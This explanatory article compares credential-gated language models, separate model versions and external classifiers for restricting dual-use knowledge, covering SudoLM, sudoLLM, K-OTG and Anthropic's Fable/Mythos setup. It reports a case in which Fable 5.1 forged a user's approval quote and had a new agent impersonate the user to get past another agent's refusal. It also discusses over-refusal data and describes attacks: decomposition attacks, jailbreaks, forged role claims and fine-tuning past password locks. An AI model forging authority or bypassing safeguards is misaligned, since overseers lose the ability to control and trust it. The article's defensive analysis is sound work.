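# Giving different users different knowledge from a language model: one credential-gated model or separate versions

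## Why would one language model tell different users different things?

A language model is an AI system that writes text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Providers usually offer the same model to everyone, but a model may contain knowledge that some people need for their work and others should not have. A provider can handle this in two broad ways. It can run one model and release the restricted knowledge only to users whose authority it has checked, or it can build a separate version for each group of users and leave the restricted knowledge out of the versions for everyone else.

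*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from a question a user might ask a language model, "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine researcher might ask this because vaccines train the immune system to recognise such features. Someone who wants to alter a virus so that it evades existing immunity might ask it too. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A provider that cannot tell the two people apart faces the dual-use dilemma, because it must either help both or refuse both.

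A company may want its AI assistant to withhold information from some staff because it is confidential, even if it isn't dangerous. If someone asks what the sales team earns, the assistant should answer a personnel manager but not an intern. As with dangerous information, the wording of the question isn't enough to decide who should get an answer, because the manager and the intern can type exactly the same words.

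An important difference between the cases is where the information is found. The facts about viral proteins appear throughout the published biology that a model learns from. The salaries are in a file that the company controls, and they change every year.

### Where a model keeps what it knows

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights hold everything the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers train the network by showing it examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The first and longest stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The resources for building a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.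 After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images.

Parametric knowledge is the knowledge a model holds in its weights. Nobody can attach a list of permitted users to a fact about antibodies, as they could to a salary file, because training has spread the fact across billions of numbers and mixed it with the rest of immunology. Removing the fact after training is also hard. Drawing on earlier surveys, Wybitul notes that developers struggle to define a capability precisely, remove it without damaging others, and identify which training examples produced it.

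Developers can also put controls around a model. The most common control is a classifier, a smaller AI system that labels a request or an answer (as restricted biology, for example) so that the surrounding software can block it. Retrieval-augmented generation lets a model use material it never learned. Software looks up relevant documents in an external database and gives them to the model along with the user's question.

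### Some vocabulary from computer security

Computer scientists faced a simpler version of this problem when many people first began to share one machine, and much of their vocabulary carries over. Suppose the person asking about salaries says that she is the personnel manager. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the American federal standards agency, calls this a claimed identity, which it defines as a "declaration of unvalidated and unverified personal attributes". She also needs a credential, which is evidence of who she is or what she may see, such as a company login, an institutional role or a secret key. Verification is the check that the credential is real and belongs to her. Authorisation is the separate decision about what a verified user may obtain. The intern would pass verification because his login is genuine, but he is not authorised to see the salaries.

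Security engineering has a standard rule for how much access to authorise, the principle of least privilege. According to NIST's *least privilege* entry, a system should restrict users' privileges to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". Under this rule, the personnel manager gets the salary records but no virology. A vaccine laboratory gets the virology it works on, but being found trustworthy does not entitle it to material on nuclear physics.

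Privileges also have to end, for instance when the personnel manager moves to another department or a laboratory loses its licence. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines revoking as taking away access that someone previously had. When a provider runs the model on its own computers, revoking access can be as simple as changing an account record. A secret phrase that unlocks a model is harder to revoke, because people share phrases and the model keeps responding to them until someone retrains it. A provider cannot take back weights that a customer has already downloaded.

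Checks can also vary in strictness. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three levels of assurance about a person's identity and let an organisation divide up an online service so that its less sensitive functions require less proof.

### The argument for checking the user

Wybitul's workshop paper applies this thinking to language models. It argues that some requests are plainly harmless and some plainly harmful, but many fall in a grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and for what purpose. A safety system that uses only the text of a request will therefore refuse some legitimate users (over-refusal) and answer some malicious ones (under-refusal). Better analysis of the text can't fix this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell these users apart.

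Under-refusals are more dangerous than they look, because an adversary can get harmful help without asking for it directly. Almost any safety system would refuse a request for help in modifying a virus to escape immune detection. But an adversary can break that request into mundane questions, including the one about surface proteins, and combine the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. No single message has to trick the model, so Wybitul argues that better defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) would not resolve the dilemma.

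Later tests support his point about over-refusal. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents routine biology tasks and deliberately constructed threats, both phrased as ordinary requests. It counted a refusal if the model declined or the provider's filter blocked the request first. The models refused the legitimate research more often than the threats. In most of the configurations tested, the filters accounted for more of the refusals than the models did. Over-refusal also affects medical education. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from the company Anthropic, refused anatomy and pharmacology exam questions of the kind that medical students answer every year.

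A user can tell the model who she is, and models do register such statements. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) added a sentence of the form "For reference, I am a [profession]" to professional questions and measured how strongly the model's internal activity represented the user as an expert. For nearly every profession, naming the relevant one produced a higher score than naming unrelated ones picked at random. The experiment did not test whether the model then gave the user more information. But the stranger can type that sentence as easily as the vaccine researcher. Wybitul raises the same objection to chat history and any other context the user supplies, and he cites attacks that work by inventing it.

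So the system needs facts about the user from outside the conversation. Wybitul proposes identity checks, institutional affiliations and government certifications, all of which are harder to fake than a claim typed into a chat. This seems right but incomplete, because the harm in a grey-zone request depends on both who is asking and why, and an identity document shows only who. Wybitul partly concedes this when he writes that basic identity checks would mainly deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. A biosafety certificate goes further, since it shows that an institution has already trusted this person with dangerous organisms. But it doesn't show what the holder intends to do with the answer, or whether the holder is the person typing.

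Developers could train the model itself to take verified facts into account, but he expects the result to be more opaque and less modular than a check in the software around the model.

### How the proposed system would work

Under Wybitul's framework, the provider refuses grey-zone requests by default, and users gain access to particular areas of knowledge by proving something about themselves. Experts in each field would first sort sensitive material into content categories by subject and risk. They could start from existing schemes such as biosafety levels, the ratings that laboratories use for handling pathogens. Those schemes rate whole organisms, which is too coarse, so the experts would divide the work on a given pathogen into parts (procuring it, cultivating it, purifying it and running the specialised equipment) and judge how often each part is used for harmless and for harmful ends.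 As evidence that this can be done, Wybitul points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already lists chemical precursors as well as finished compounds. He admits that some harmful applications may be harder to separate this way, because legitimate work may need every component.

Each category then gets its own level of verification. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, require an identity check. Information about viral surface proteins is in the high-risk category and requires a biosafety certification. The vaccine researcher from the opening case would therefore be refused at first and get her answer after showing her certificate.

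As the model writes an answer, the system classifies it and compares the category with the user's authorisations. If the system is confident that the material is restricted, it refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock it. If the case is borderline, it might let the model finish, keep a more detailed log, and run a further safety review before the user sees anything. It could also place tighter restrictions on repeat offenders. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) describes a similar approach for specialised biology software, with tiers of access by risk and a check on users' legitimacy at each tier. It was published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on biological as well as nuclear dangers.

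Nobody had tried this framework when Wybitul proposed it. He calls it "only a high-level proposal" and says nobody has validated any of his suggested ways of classifying answers for this task.

### What the checks would cost users

Where a provider already refuses a request, adding verification can only help legitimate users, who can either verify their credentials or accept the same refusal as before. That part of the case is strong, provided the checks are strict enough to stop most adversaries. Preventing under-refusals, however, can burden legitimate users, because the provider must put a barrier in front of knowledge that people now get freely.

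Wybitul estimates that a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he estimates that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an existing set of filters, mistakenly refuse around 0.5% of queries. He thinks the added friction is justified in this field, citing a 2025 study that reported that leading models had more tacit knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists.

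The 0.85% figure is a rough estimate. It comes from a dataset of a million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "patho", "genet" or "neuro", and excluded a few false matches such as "agric". (A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.) Searching for "neuro" counts a lot of harmless neuroscience, while a topic labelled only "vaccines" or "immunology" would be missed. Data from consumer tiers is also weak evidence about laboratories that use a model through business accounts. And an average over all conversations doesn't show how unevenly the burden would fall. Most people would never notice the barrier, but a virologist would meet it every working day until she had verified her credentials, and a biology student with no biosafety certificate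 could not get past it at all.

Wybitul puts the cost of identity checks at under two dollars per user, paid once. In his reference list, one such service, Stripe Identity, starts at two dollars, so "about two dollars and up" would be a safer estimate. Either way, this is trivial compared with the cost of running a model. He doesn't estimate the cost of the high-risk certifications, which take far more effort to obtain.

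### Why not just build separate models?

Wybitul calls training separate versions the most straightforward approach. He considers it robust because if the model that serves unverified users never learned the restricted virology, no prompt will extract it; the knowledge is "physically absent". But he rejects the approach as impractical because a provider would have to train and maintain "potentially dozens of model variants".

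Others also judge separate models impractical. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call separately trained models the gold standard for access control but prohibitively expensive. Tao (2025), in *A Slice or the Whole Pie?*, argues that a firm selling a basic and a premium service would rather adjust one model than maintain several, though Tao's experiments were on image models. All three works propose an alternative to separate models, which is a reason to look for evidence that separate models are impractical.

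Whether separate versions are practical depends on how many are needed and how each is trained. If a provider restricts *n* subjects and a user may have access to any combination of them, there are 2ⁿ possible capability profiles, or sets of knowledge areas that a group may use. Four subjects give 16 profiles and ten give 1,024. No developer could pre-train a leading model a thousand times, but real user groups may need only two or three profiles, and a developer can fine-tune several versions from a common base. One special version for vetted biologists could therefore be practical even if dozens of full training runs are not.

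Separate versions still require verification, because somebody has to decide who may use which one. An attacker can't extract knowledge from a model that lacks it, however cleverly he words his prompts, but he can get all of that knowledge with a stolen login to the laboratory's version.

Between one shared model and fully separate ones lie several intermediate designs. The main arrangements are these:

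| Arrangement | Where the restricted knowledge sits | What keeps it from the wrong user |
|---|---|---|
| Trained gate | In weights that serve everyone | The model's own learned habit of disclosing it only when a credential is present |
| External gate | In weights that serve everyone | Account permissions and classifiers outside the model |
| Separate versions | Only in the weights of versions for authorised groups | The provider gives other users a version without it |
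| One network with removable modules | In parts of the network, each trained on one subject | The provider switches off the parts that a user may not use |
| Restricted documents outside the weights | In a database | The software fetches only documents that the user may read |

The last row suits the salary question well. If the company never trains a model on its pay records, it can handle the intern's request with ordinary file permissions, as businesses have for decades. The vaccine researcher's question is harder to handle, because a model trained on a wide range of biology texts has probably learned the answer already.

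## Can a model be trained to check a user's credential itself?

A provider that wants one model for everyone could train it to disclose restricted knowledge only to users who supply a credential. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed a simple form of this approach in *SUDOLM*. The name echoes sudo, the Unix command that lets a permitted user act as administrator.

They have in mind someone like a licensed doctor who asks a model about prescription drugs and gets the refusal meant for the general public. They rejected separate versions for much the same reason as Wybitul. They also considered a filter outside the model, but objected that a model without information about who is asking may mix restricted and unrestricted material in one answer. The filter would then have to block the whole answer, including the parts the user was allowed to read. A model with information about the user's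 authority could leave out the restricted parts as it wrote.

### How SudoLM learns its key

Liu and colleagues divide a model's parametric knowledge into public knowledge, which is open to everyone, and privileged knowledge, which is only for people with a key. When the model f receives only a question x, its reply f(x) may draw only on public knowledge, and it should refuse if the question concerns privileged knowledge. When it also receives the key, its reply f(key, x) may draw on both kinds.

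The key is a string of ten tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) picked at random from the model's vocabulary. It looks like nonsense in several languages, so nobody will type it by accident. The method comes from backdoor attacks, in which a saboteur trains a model to change its behavior when a trigger phrase appears. Here the model's owner plants the trigger, which is the key. The key goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service places ahead of the user's text. When the researchers put it in the user's message instead, the model treated it as garbled foreign text and tried to translate it.

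In one SudoLM example, a user whose teeth feel rough after a whitening treatment asks whether to worry and how long the roughness will last. The medical version of SudoLM treats this question as privileged. If the same user also asked how many grams of flour are in a cup, that question would be public.

| Question | Key present? | Correct reply | Reply to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour (public) | No | An answer | A refusal |
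| Flour (public) | Yes | An answer | A refusal |
| Teeth (privileged) | No | A refusal | An answer |
| Teeth (privileged) | Yes | An answer | A refusal |

Only the answer to the question about teeth depended on the key. With the key, the trained model explained that dehydrated enamel could cause the roughness and suggested a desensitising toothpaste. Without it, the model apologised and told the user to consult a professional.

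The training uses direct preference optimisation, a standard fine-tuning method in which each example consists of a question, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. For a privileged question with the key, the method gives each reply y a reward:

r(y) = β log [ f(y | key, x) / f_ref(y | key, x) ]

Here f(y | key, x) is the probability that the model now gives that reply, and f_ref is the probability that it would have given it before this training began. The reward is therefore positive if training has made the reply more likely. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

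loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. At the start, both rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the preferred reply's reward to 3 more than the other's, the loss falls to 0.05. The loss for public questions uses the same formula without the key, and the total loss is the sum of these two losses.

The published sum has no term for the third row of the table, the privileged question without a key. But Liu and colleagues call for such pairs when they describe their training data, with the refusal as the preferred reply. These pairs are essential because nothing else in the training would teach the model to refuse.

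### How often did SudoLM open without the key?

The researchers tried two scenarios on three of Meta's Llama models. In the first, all medical knowledge was privileged. They built the training pairs from about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online forum, and kept a fifth of them for testing. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 non-medical questions to use as the public ones.

The second scenario protected particular facts, as a company might protect personnel files. It used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned each model until it had memorised the facts about these authors. They then made 20 of the authors privileged, so the 400 questions about them required the key and the other 3,600 stayed public.

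They measured precision, the share of the model's answers that it should have given, and recall, the share of permitted requests that it answered. The last column below is calculated from their published figures.

| Scenario | Model | Precision | Recall | Privileged questions answered without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama 2 7B | 99.50% | 100% | about 0.8% |
| Medical | Llama 2 13B | 100% | 100% | none |
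| Medical | Llama 3 8B | 99.67% | 100% | about 0.5% |
| Invented authors | Llama 2 7B | 98.26% | 97.43% | about 17% (69 of 400) |
| Invented authors | Llama 2 13B | 99.88% | 98.07% | about 1% (5 of 400) |
| Invented authors | Llama 3 8B | 98.88% | 95.30% | about 11% (43 of 400) |

Precision is misleadingly high in the second scenario because the model is allowed to answer nearly all the test questions. A model that ignored the key and answered everything would still score 90.91%. The leak rate in the last column is what matters to a person whose file is supposed to be private, and 11% or 17% is too high for personnel records. The researchers also seem to have used the same 400 privileged questions for training and testing, so the model leaked answers to questions it had been trained to refuse.

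Authorised users lost very little performance. With the key, the medical Llama 3 model scored 92.5 for its medical answers, against 91.8 for a model with ordinary medical fine-tuning and no gate. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the original model scored 65.2. Ordinary medical fine-tuning lowered that to 64.3, and the gated model scored 63.9 with the key.

The MMLU score was also 63.9 without the key, which is odd because MMLU includes several medical subjects, and a model that refused all medical questions should have lost marks on them. Perhaps the gate didn't extend from forum questions to exam questions. Or perhaps the scoring compared the probabilities of the answer letters, as many MMLU tests do, so the model had no way to refuse. In either case, the medical knowledge was still available to anyone who asked in a different format.

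Liu and colleagues also tested wrong keys, ten at each of three lengths, and every model refused every privileged question. It isn't clear why wrong keys produced no leaks when leaving out the key produced dozens. Guessing is a minor worry anyway, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token keys. An intruder would have a better chance of getting the key from someone who has it.

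### What happens when the key gets out

The model learns to respond to a key, but it can't check who supplied it. If a doctor sends the key to a friend, the friend can use it to get the same access as the doctor. SudoLM also has only one key and two levels of access, so it can't give a vaccine laboratory access to virology without giving it all other privileged knowledge, which violates the principle of least privilege.

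To withdraw a leaked key, the provider would probably have to retrain the model, as with any secret phrase that a model has learned. It would also have to test the model again and send every authorised user a new key, which would be impractical if keys leaked often. Liu and colleagues list the fixed key as a limitation where credentials need frequent updates.

The gate also leaves the restricted knowledge in the model's weights. *No More, No Less* (2026) makes this criticism of behavioural rules in general and proposes limiting how much of the network's internal computation each user can draw on. The danger is greatest if outsiders can alter the model. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that an adversary can fine-tune a password-protected model to show the locked behaviour without learning the password.

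Their remedy is to replace the key in the text with a list of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the model's weights. The model works normally as released, and a second set of abilities appears only after the user rearranges those weights. The developer has to train both arrangements together from the start, which adds about 5% to the computing needed for pre-training. In one test, the rearranged model recalled all 400 facts from a set of invented biographies, while the ordinary arrangement recalled none. Fine-tuning the ordinary arrangement on half of the biographies did not let it recall facts from the other half, and a key was almost useless unless more than 90% of it was correct.

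This is better evidence of resistance to tampering than SudoLM offers, but the largest model had only 650 million weights, and El Feghali and colleagues give no cryptographic proof of security. An authorised user can still copy the key, which for that model is a file of about 13 kilobytes. If the weights are public, the provider can't cancel the key.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) keeps a key in the text but stores the private knowledge in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a shared base model. A valid key token switches on one particular adapter. If the token is wrong or missing, the system uses a different adapter that removes personal details from the reply.

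### Letting the service vouch for the user

A provider can keep users from sharing keys by never showing them the keys. When the doctor logs in, the service checks her account and adds the key to the system prompt. She has no key to give away, and the provider can end her access through her account. SudoLM would work this way without modification, since its key already belongs in the system prompt. The provider would still have to keep the model from repeating the key to a user who tricked it into revealing its instructions.

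*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) uses word choice instead of a password to show the model whether a user is authorised. The service authenticates the user, and then a small language model rewords every question before the main model sees it. The small model can always use the 500 most common English words. The researchers split the remaining vocabulary at random into two halves and made the small model strongly favour one half for authorised users and the other for everyone else. For example, the main model might receive "Which property is necessary for both paramagnetism and ferromagnetism?" from an ordinary user, but a question about which property is "essential for both paramagnetic and ferromagnetic materials" from an authorised one. The meaning is the same, but the main model learns to recognise the difference in vocabulary and to answer or refuse accordingly.

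An outsider gains nothing by copying an expert's phrasing, because the service rewords his question too. Publishing the two word lists wouldn't help him either. Rewording only slightly lowered a strong model's accuracy on a set of exam questions, from 89.2% to between 88% and 89%. But exam questions can be paraphrased without much change in meaning, so the test doesn't show how rewording would affect a contract or computer code, where the exact wording matters.

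Saha and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, to withhold medical and legal answers from unauthorised users. Their medical training questions came from the same online doctor service as SudoLM's, and they also tested the models on medical exams not used in training. The results suggest that a good score on the doctor-service questions may not carry over to other medical questions. After ordinary fine-tuning on the original questions, GPT-4o refused every unauthorised question of the kind it had trained on but only 1% of those from MedQA, a medical exam. After training on the reworded questions, it refused all the MedQA questions. GPT-4.1-mini did much worse, refusing 63.8% of the MedQA questions and 56.6% of the medical questions in MMLU.

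The stricter gate made GPT-4o refuse some questions from authorised experts, about 5% of those in MedQA and 15% of those in LegalBench, a legal test. One common type of jailbreak succeeded less than 1% of the time against the version of GPT-4o trained on reworded questions, compared with 12% to 15% after ordinary fine-tuning. It still succeeded in 23% to 44% of attempts against GPT-4.1-mini. The method's success therefore depends heavily on the model, and a provider would have to measure it again for each new one.

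Companies usually need more than two levels of access. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model had to distinguish 20 job roles, from chief executive to junior staff, with senior roles inheriting the permissions of those below them. The system put the user's role before each request. The paper compared classifiers, which only decided whether to allow the request, with generative models, which had to write either the answer or a refusal.

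They used an existing collection of requests, which they divided among the roles by similarity of subject, and a set of office requests that an AI model wrote for the purpose. The table shows the most accurate classifier and the most accurate generating model on each set. A slightly lower rate of wrong refusals decided the tie in the last row.

| Requests | Method | Accuracy | Unauthorised requests allowed | Authorised requests refused |
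|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing collection | Classifier | 90.0% | 18.9% | 4.7% |
| Existing collection | Generating model | 79.7% | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| Office requests | Classifier | 89.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Office requests | Generating model | 85.3% | 31.2% | 5.3% |

Almheiri and colleagues put the classifiers' overall advantage at roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. The gap on the office requests is weak evidence because accuracy there varied by about eight points between runs, but the gap on the existing collection is more convincing.

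Even the best classifiers allowed about a fifth or a quarter of the requests they should have stopped. They rejected invented outsiders almost every time but did much worse with real employees asking for things outside their role, which is the intern's case. On the existing collection, the best classifier stopped 81% of such requests. Some of these errors may have occurred because the researchers assigned permissions artificially, so two nearly identical questions could belong to different roles. A real company would have clearer rules, but it would also hire people and reorganise departments, and the study did not address how to add or change a role after training.

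Users could also try to override the role the system had supplied, for example by claiming in their message to be the chief executive. One classifier resisted 70% of these attempts, and 87% after training on similar ones.

### When scrambling replaces a refusal

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, adds a software lock to the learned one. The model first trains on two copies of each example. In one copy, a key comes before the question and the model learns to answer. In the other, the key is missing and the model learns to produce a marker meaning "blocked". Khan then adds software that, just before the model chooses its next word, scrambles the list of numbers representing what it is about to write. The software changes the order of the numbers, flips some of their signs and applies a few reflections. The numbers no longer correspond to sensible words unless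 the software has the right key, which lets it undo the scrambling exactly.

There were three keys, for general questions, programming and mathematics. Each key worked on at least 91% of prompts in its own subject and at most 10% in another subject. With no key, the output was useless. The tests were very small, with around 20 items in each main benchmark. With the lock installed, one of the two models solved 67% of arithmetic problems when given the key, compared with 94% for the original model. The lock also slowed writing by about 40%, although Khan expects better software to reduce that.

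In normal service, the scrambling adds almost no protection. Khan recommends that the service hold the keys, and in his production design a check outside the model returns the "blocked" marker for any request without a key before the model generates anything. The scrambling could matter if a request got past that check, but Khan acknowledges that an intruder who controlled the software could also remove the scrambling step.

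### What is left for the model to decide?

K-OTG raises the question of why any of these designs needs a trained gate, since a service that has verified the user could enforce the result itself. One possible reason is that the model understands the question. An account record shows that the user is an intern, but something still has to recognise that "what does the sales team take home?" is about salaries. A classifier can also do this, and in the role experiments it did so better than a model that was also writing the answer.

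The other reason, which Liu and colleagues gave at the start, is that a gated model could write a useful answer from public knowledge where a filter would have to block everything. This would be the strongest advantage if it worked, but their experiments don't test it. Their training pairs contain only full answers and outright refusals, and they didn't compare the gated model with an external filter.

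 Saha and colleagues make a more modest case, offering their gate as an extra layer of protection alongside filters. Their GPT-4o results support that.

For any of this to work, a model has to act on the authority it has been given. *SudoBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests this in AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). It has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm with a fixed list of who may do what. The scenarios in each pair have the same prompt but different authorisation, so the agent should comply in one and refuse in the other. In some pairs the difference is whether the user has permission, and in others it is whether the agent may take instructions from a particular source, such as a document it has opened. The agent passes only if it gets both scenarios right.

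Without any information about authorisation, all ten leading models passed fewer than 16% of the pairs. This is a poor measure of their judgement, because the two scenarios in each pair look the same and a model that behaves consistently must get one of them wrong. When the researchers supplied the information, the best scores rose to between 67% and 73%, so even these models mishandled more than a quarter of the pairs.

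*Same Action, Different Justification* reports a related problem with AI judges that approve an agent's actions, such as payments or database changes. It compares pairs of cases in which the action is identical but only one is properly authorised. Judges that saw only the action and its details scored near zero when the answer depended on whether someone had validly delegated the authority. When they had to decide whether the chain of approvals was verifiable, their usual mistake was to approve actions they shouldn't have.

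Models can also give too much weight to authority that nobody has verified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, measures how readily a model treats an unverifiable claim of permission as verified and then does something it would otherwise decline. One AI model ran about 4,100 test sessions with each model tested, and another scored the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims about as readily as the earlier Mythos 5 and somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, so a newer model can be worse in this respect than another recent one. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models and don't show how often models would accept such claims in ordinary use.

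Sometimes the model itself made the false claim. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In another, a second AI agent refused to post a code review because it had no direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent and, writing as the user, claimed to have written the review. The user had asked for the review to be posted but had not written it. A control outside the model blocked the command.

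If a gate reads credentials from text, a user or another agent who can write that text can forge them in this way. The service can prevent this only by sending the credential through a channel that neither of them can write to. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic relies on safeguards outside the model, not the model's reading of a credential, to determine what restricted biology each group of users can obtain.

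## How do account permissions and classifiers control one shared model?

Anthropic uses an external gate for its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos services. In the system card for the first versions, released on 9 June 2026, Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one new model, with the same weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Only a small number of vetted users can use Mythos, and Anthropic lifts some of those safeguards for them.

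Anthropic had earlier judged a model of this class too risky for general sale. In April it gave that model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic said in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that it had hoped to offer the same level of ability to all its customers once its safeguards were strong enough.

The system card indicates what abilities there were to withhold. In one test, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, succeeded in 8.8%. When the task was to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description, the gap was much smaller, at 83.8% against 78.1%. The new model therefore stood out mainly for its skill at exploiting flaws. That skill probably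 overlaps a good deal with the programming ability that ordinary customers were paying for, which makes it hard to remove one without weakening the other.

### The path of one request

Suppose the vaccine researcher asks Fable 5 her question about viral surface proteins. Her account first determines which configuration she may use and which safeguards apply to her. An ordinary account gets Fable with every safeguard on, and nothing she types about her job will change that.

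Classifiers then check the conversation. For cybersecurity, Anthropic does this in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, screens all traffic. When the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. This lets a provider run a light check on everything and use the heavier one only for flagged conversations. The biology classifier was trained on examples based on written rules about what is restricted.

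The checking continues after the first message because a long task can look harmless at first. ExploitBench has a model try to build attacks on part of the Chrome browser. In a test on it where nobody was trying to avoid detection, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

If the classifiers find nothing, Fable answers the request. If they block it, the result depends on how the researcher reached the model. At launch, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Developers using the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, got a refusal with a category attached unless they had turned on fallback. The researcher would therefore probably have received Opus's answer to her question. If her account had biology permission, the full model would have answered.

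Fallback requires a weaker model that can safely handle blocked requests. Opus 4.8 has looser cyber safeguards than Fable, so the protection comes largely from Opus 4.8 being worse at the dangerous tasks. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, observed that it would still give users impressive, though not unique, dual-use abilities.

### Two switches and four profiles

Anthropic can lift the cyber and biology safeguards independently. At launch it described three of the four possible combinations:

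| Cyber safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | The general public |
| Lifted | On | Project Glasswing partners |
| On | Lifted | Selected life scientists, in a programme then still to open |
| Lifted | Lifted | None of the launch programmes |

The product names correspond only loosely to these profiles. The launch announcement describes the biologists' version as Fable 5 without its biology safeguards in one place and as Mythos 5 in another. The weights are identical, so the name makes no technical difference.

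The main advantage of this design is that the provider could add a profile without training another language model. Ten restricted subjects allow 1,024 profiles, which would need only ten switches and classifiers good enough to recognise each subject. The difficulty is in getting the classifiers to distinguish each subject from closely related ones.

Two switches are still coarse by the standard of least privilege, because the biology safeguards cover both virology and toxicology, and a vaccine laboratory may need only virology. For version 5.1, released in September, Anthropic gave approved life scientists a set of safeguards designed for professional research, rather than simply removing the safeguards as it had before.

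A provider can also share a restricted model's results without giving users access to the model itself. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. It now runs on Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The customer gets a list of flaws and proposed patches but can't use the model for anything else, such as writing an attack. This is closer to least privilege than an open conversation with Mythos. But a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the safety of this arrangement depends largely on whether customers can submit other people's code.

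### What did ordinary users lose?

Anthropic counted fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch, but they were very unevenly distributed. The education company DeepLearning.AI collected results from several independent testers in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its ten-test Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Another testing firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity.

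Vals AI scored Fable twice, once letting Opus 4.8 retry the questions Fable refused and once counting each refusal as a failure. The overall scores were almost the same, but the scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, were very different.

| Test | With Opus 4.8 answering refused questions | With refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
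| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The gap on GPQA Diamond is almost 38 percentage points, and all of it comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus then got right, so Fable must have refused at least that share of the exam. A student using the app would score roughly 93%, while a developer who had not set up fallback would score roughly 56%.

Fallback therefore removed most of the damage on exam questions, but the safeguards seem to have hurt performance more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on extended tasks, the safeguards interrupted about 35% of them. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over some or all of the work. The two groups contained different tasks, so the safeguards may not account for the whole difference.

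A customer who read only the usual over-refusal statistics could easily have missed this problem. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the requests sent through the API in Anthropic's standard test of sensitive but harmless requests. That test covers 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, and a model can do extremely well on it even if a classifier sends most biology questions elsewhere. The medical students' exam questions that Fable refused show the problem better.

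Many of the false positives were deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" means that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model because it wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly. That seems a reasonable trade for customers who want help with accounts or ordinary programming, but a biologist was paying for a new model and mostly getting the old one.

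Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping rival developers build leading AI systems. Unlike the biologist, users affected by this safeguard were not initially told that it was limiting the model's help. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and it replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to Opus.

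### Which model had the testers measured?

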